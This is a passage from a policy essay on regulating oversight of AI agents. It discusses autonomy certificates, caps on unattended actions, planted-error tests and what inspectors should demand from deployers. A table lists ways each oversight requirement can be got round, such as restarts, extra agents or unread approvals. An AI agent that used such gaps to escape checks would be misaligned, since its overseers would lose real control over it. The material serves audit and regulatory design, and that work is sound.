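*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case" to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. An autonomy case is an evidence-backed argument that the agent acts at a particular level and no higher, modelled on the safety cases developers write to show that a system is safe in a given setting. The outside body would then run its own private tests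 and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

Each certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. Changing any of these can invalidate the certificate and require the developer to reapply, though approval could be faster for minor changes. This rule would address the common problem of an agent gaining a new tool without anyone noticing. It could also be expensive for the supplier company, which may change models every few months and has a database unlike anyone else's.

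The certificate's main weakness here is that, like the levels it is based on, it ignores running time. The supplier agent could keep a fourth-level certificate whether it ran for ten minutes or five days. The certificate would show that the agent asks for approval, but not that anyone considers the request. Feng and colleagues recognise the related problem that an agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

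An outside body could fix this by adding a maximum number of unattended actions to the certificate. An inspector would then only need to compare the certificate with the agent's current settings and logs.

| Requirement | Cost to the supplier company per night | Easiest way around it | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | $1,000, plus damage from missed errors | Approving without reading, or using scripts | Easy to see approvals, hard to see attention |
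| Two-hour cap | $440 | Restarts, several agents or a faster model | Easy |
| 95% of errors found within 500 actions | $470 to $580, plus the cost of the test | Easy planted errors | Hard, but informative |
| Autonomy certificate | The assessor's fee, plus whatever checks the company makes | A longer run at the same level | Easy |

A combination would probably work better than any one of these. The law could require approval for a few irreversible actions and set a default cap on unattended actions for everything else. A deployer could get a longer interval by showing that its detection delay is short enough, much as airlines must show that their engines are reliable before flying twin-engine planes further from an airport. Small companies could then follow the default without running a statistical test, and companies with good evidence could skip pointless checks.

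### Should the law prescribe how people oversee agents?

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that "it's too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". Its main example is a rule that people must approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such a rule would also make experienced users of Claude Code, who tend to monitor the agent and interrupt it, go back to approving each action as beginners tend to. Anthropic would rather have policymakers ask whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene.

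Passi and Singh doubt that people are usually in a position to oversee an agent effectively. If users can't see enough of what an agent does or have too little control over it, a pause button or an approval prompt provides only "nominal" oversight. Users also need to know what the system can and can't do, and to have a chance to intervene in time. Otherwise they become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh want developers and deployers to share the responsibility. Developers would make agents easier to inspect and steer. Deployers would give reviewers time, training and authority, and would secure access to incident records and independent review.

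Passi and Singh agree with Anthropic that reviewing every action would destroy much of an agent's value, and Anthropic acknowledges that less human oversight gives agents more room to misread what users want. They differ mainly on how much to rely on a person's ability to intervene. Article 14 is close to Anthropic's position because it requires that people be able to monitor and stop the system. A company can meet this requirement on paper, but critics want evidence that its oversight works.

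Anthropic has a commercial interest in light rules, but its argument against mandatory approval is strong, and its later experiment with professional testers supports it. The argument is much weaker against a cap or a maximum detection delay, which leave deployers free to choose how they check. Anthropic's February study didn't measure how many errors its experienced users caught. Anthropic thinks the shift to monitoring may be slower or different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

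The critics' evidence is also limited. Passi and Singh base much of their account on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, which shows in detail how oversight fails but not how much harm audit rights would prevent. A performance standard would address both sides' main concern, because it would allow any way of working that is proven to find errors.

### What an inspector should ask to see

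*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the supplier agent has a stop button, but only an experiment can show that the clerk would notice a reason to press it. Inspectors can't run experiments everywhere, but they can ask deployers for the results of experiments the deployers have run themselves.

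An inspector should first find out who does the checking. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often use an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence names the reviewer and records what that person may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they contact next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The inspector can also ask the clerk on duty to stop the agent and time how long it takes.

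The inspector should then ask for four kinds of record:

- run logs that show every action, restart, sub-agent and check under one job number
- the calculation behind the check interval, with the source and date of each figure
- the results of planted-error tests, separately for each type of error and each checker
- a timeline of every incident, from the agent's first wrong action to the final repair

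**Run logs.** The inspector picks a random action from a random night and asks which check covered it. At the supplier company, the log should link action 1,200 to the check at 3:36 a.m., the name of the clerk on call, and the register entries the program looked up. If the log shows only a two-second approval, the action was never checked. The inspector should also find the longest unattended run of the past six months, because an average can hide a weekend when nobody came in.

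An inspector can redo the arithmetic in an interval calculation in a minute, but the figures behind it take longer to verify. An error rate of 0.0005 should come from a review of past work by the current agent, and the company should be able to say how many errors that review was likely to miss. The inspector should ask whether the cost of delay includes losses to outsiders, and whether the company knows the longest delay it could survive.

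Finding 40 of 50 planted errors proves little if all 50 were wrong postcodes. The inspector should read a sample of the planted errors, check that some appeared late in a session, and ask how many correct records the checker rejected. If the company has never run such a test, the inspector can supply 20 errors and ask it to run one. If the checker finds only 10 of them, a claimed detection rate of 80% is almost certainly too high.

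Each incident timeline should give separate times for the error, the first warning, when someone understood it, the end of the agent's run, the repair, and the notice to anyone affected. For the false police tip, this would separate the delay in finding the tip from the delay in telling the police. Requiring the time of the first warning matters because companies may otherwise leave it out. For example, a timeline of the Hugging Face break-in that started with the attack would omit the alert that OpenAI's staff received 13 days earlier.
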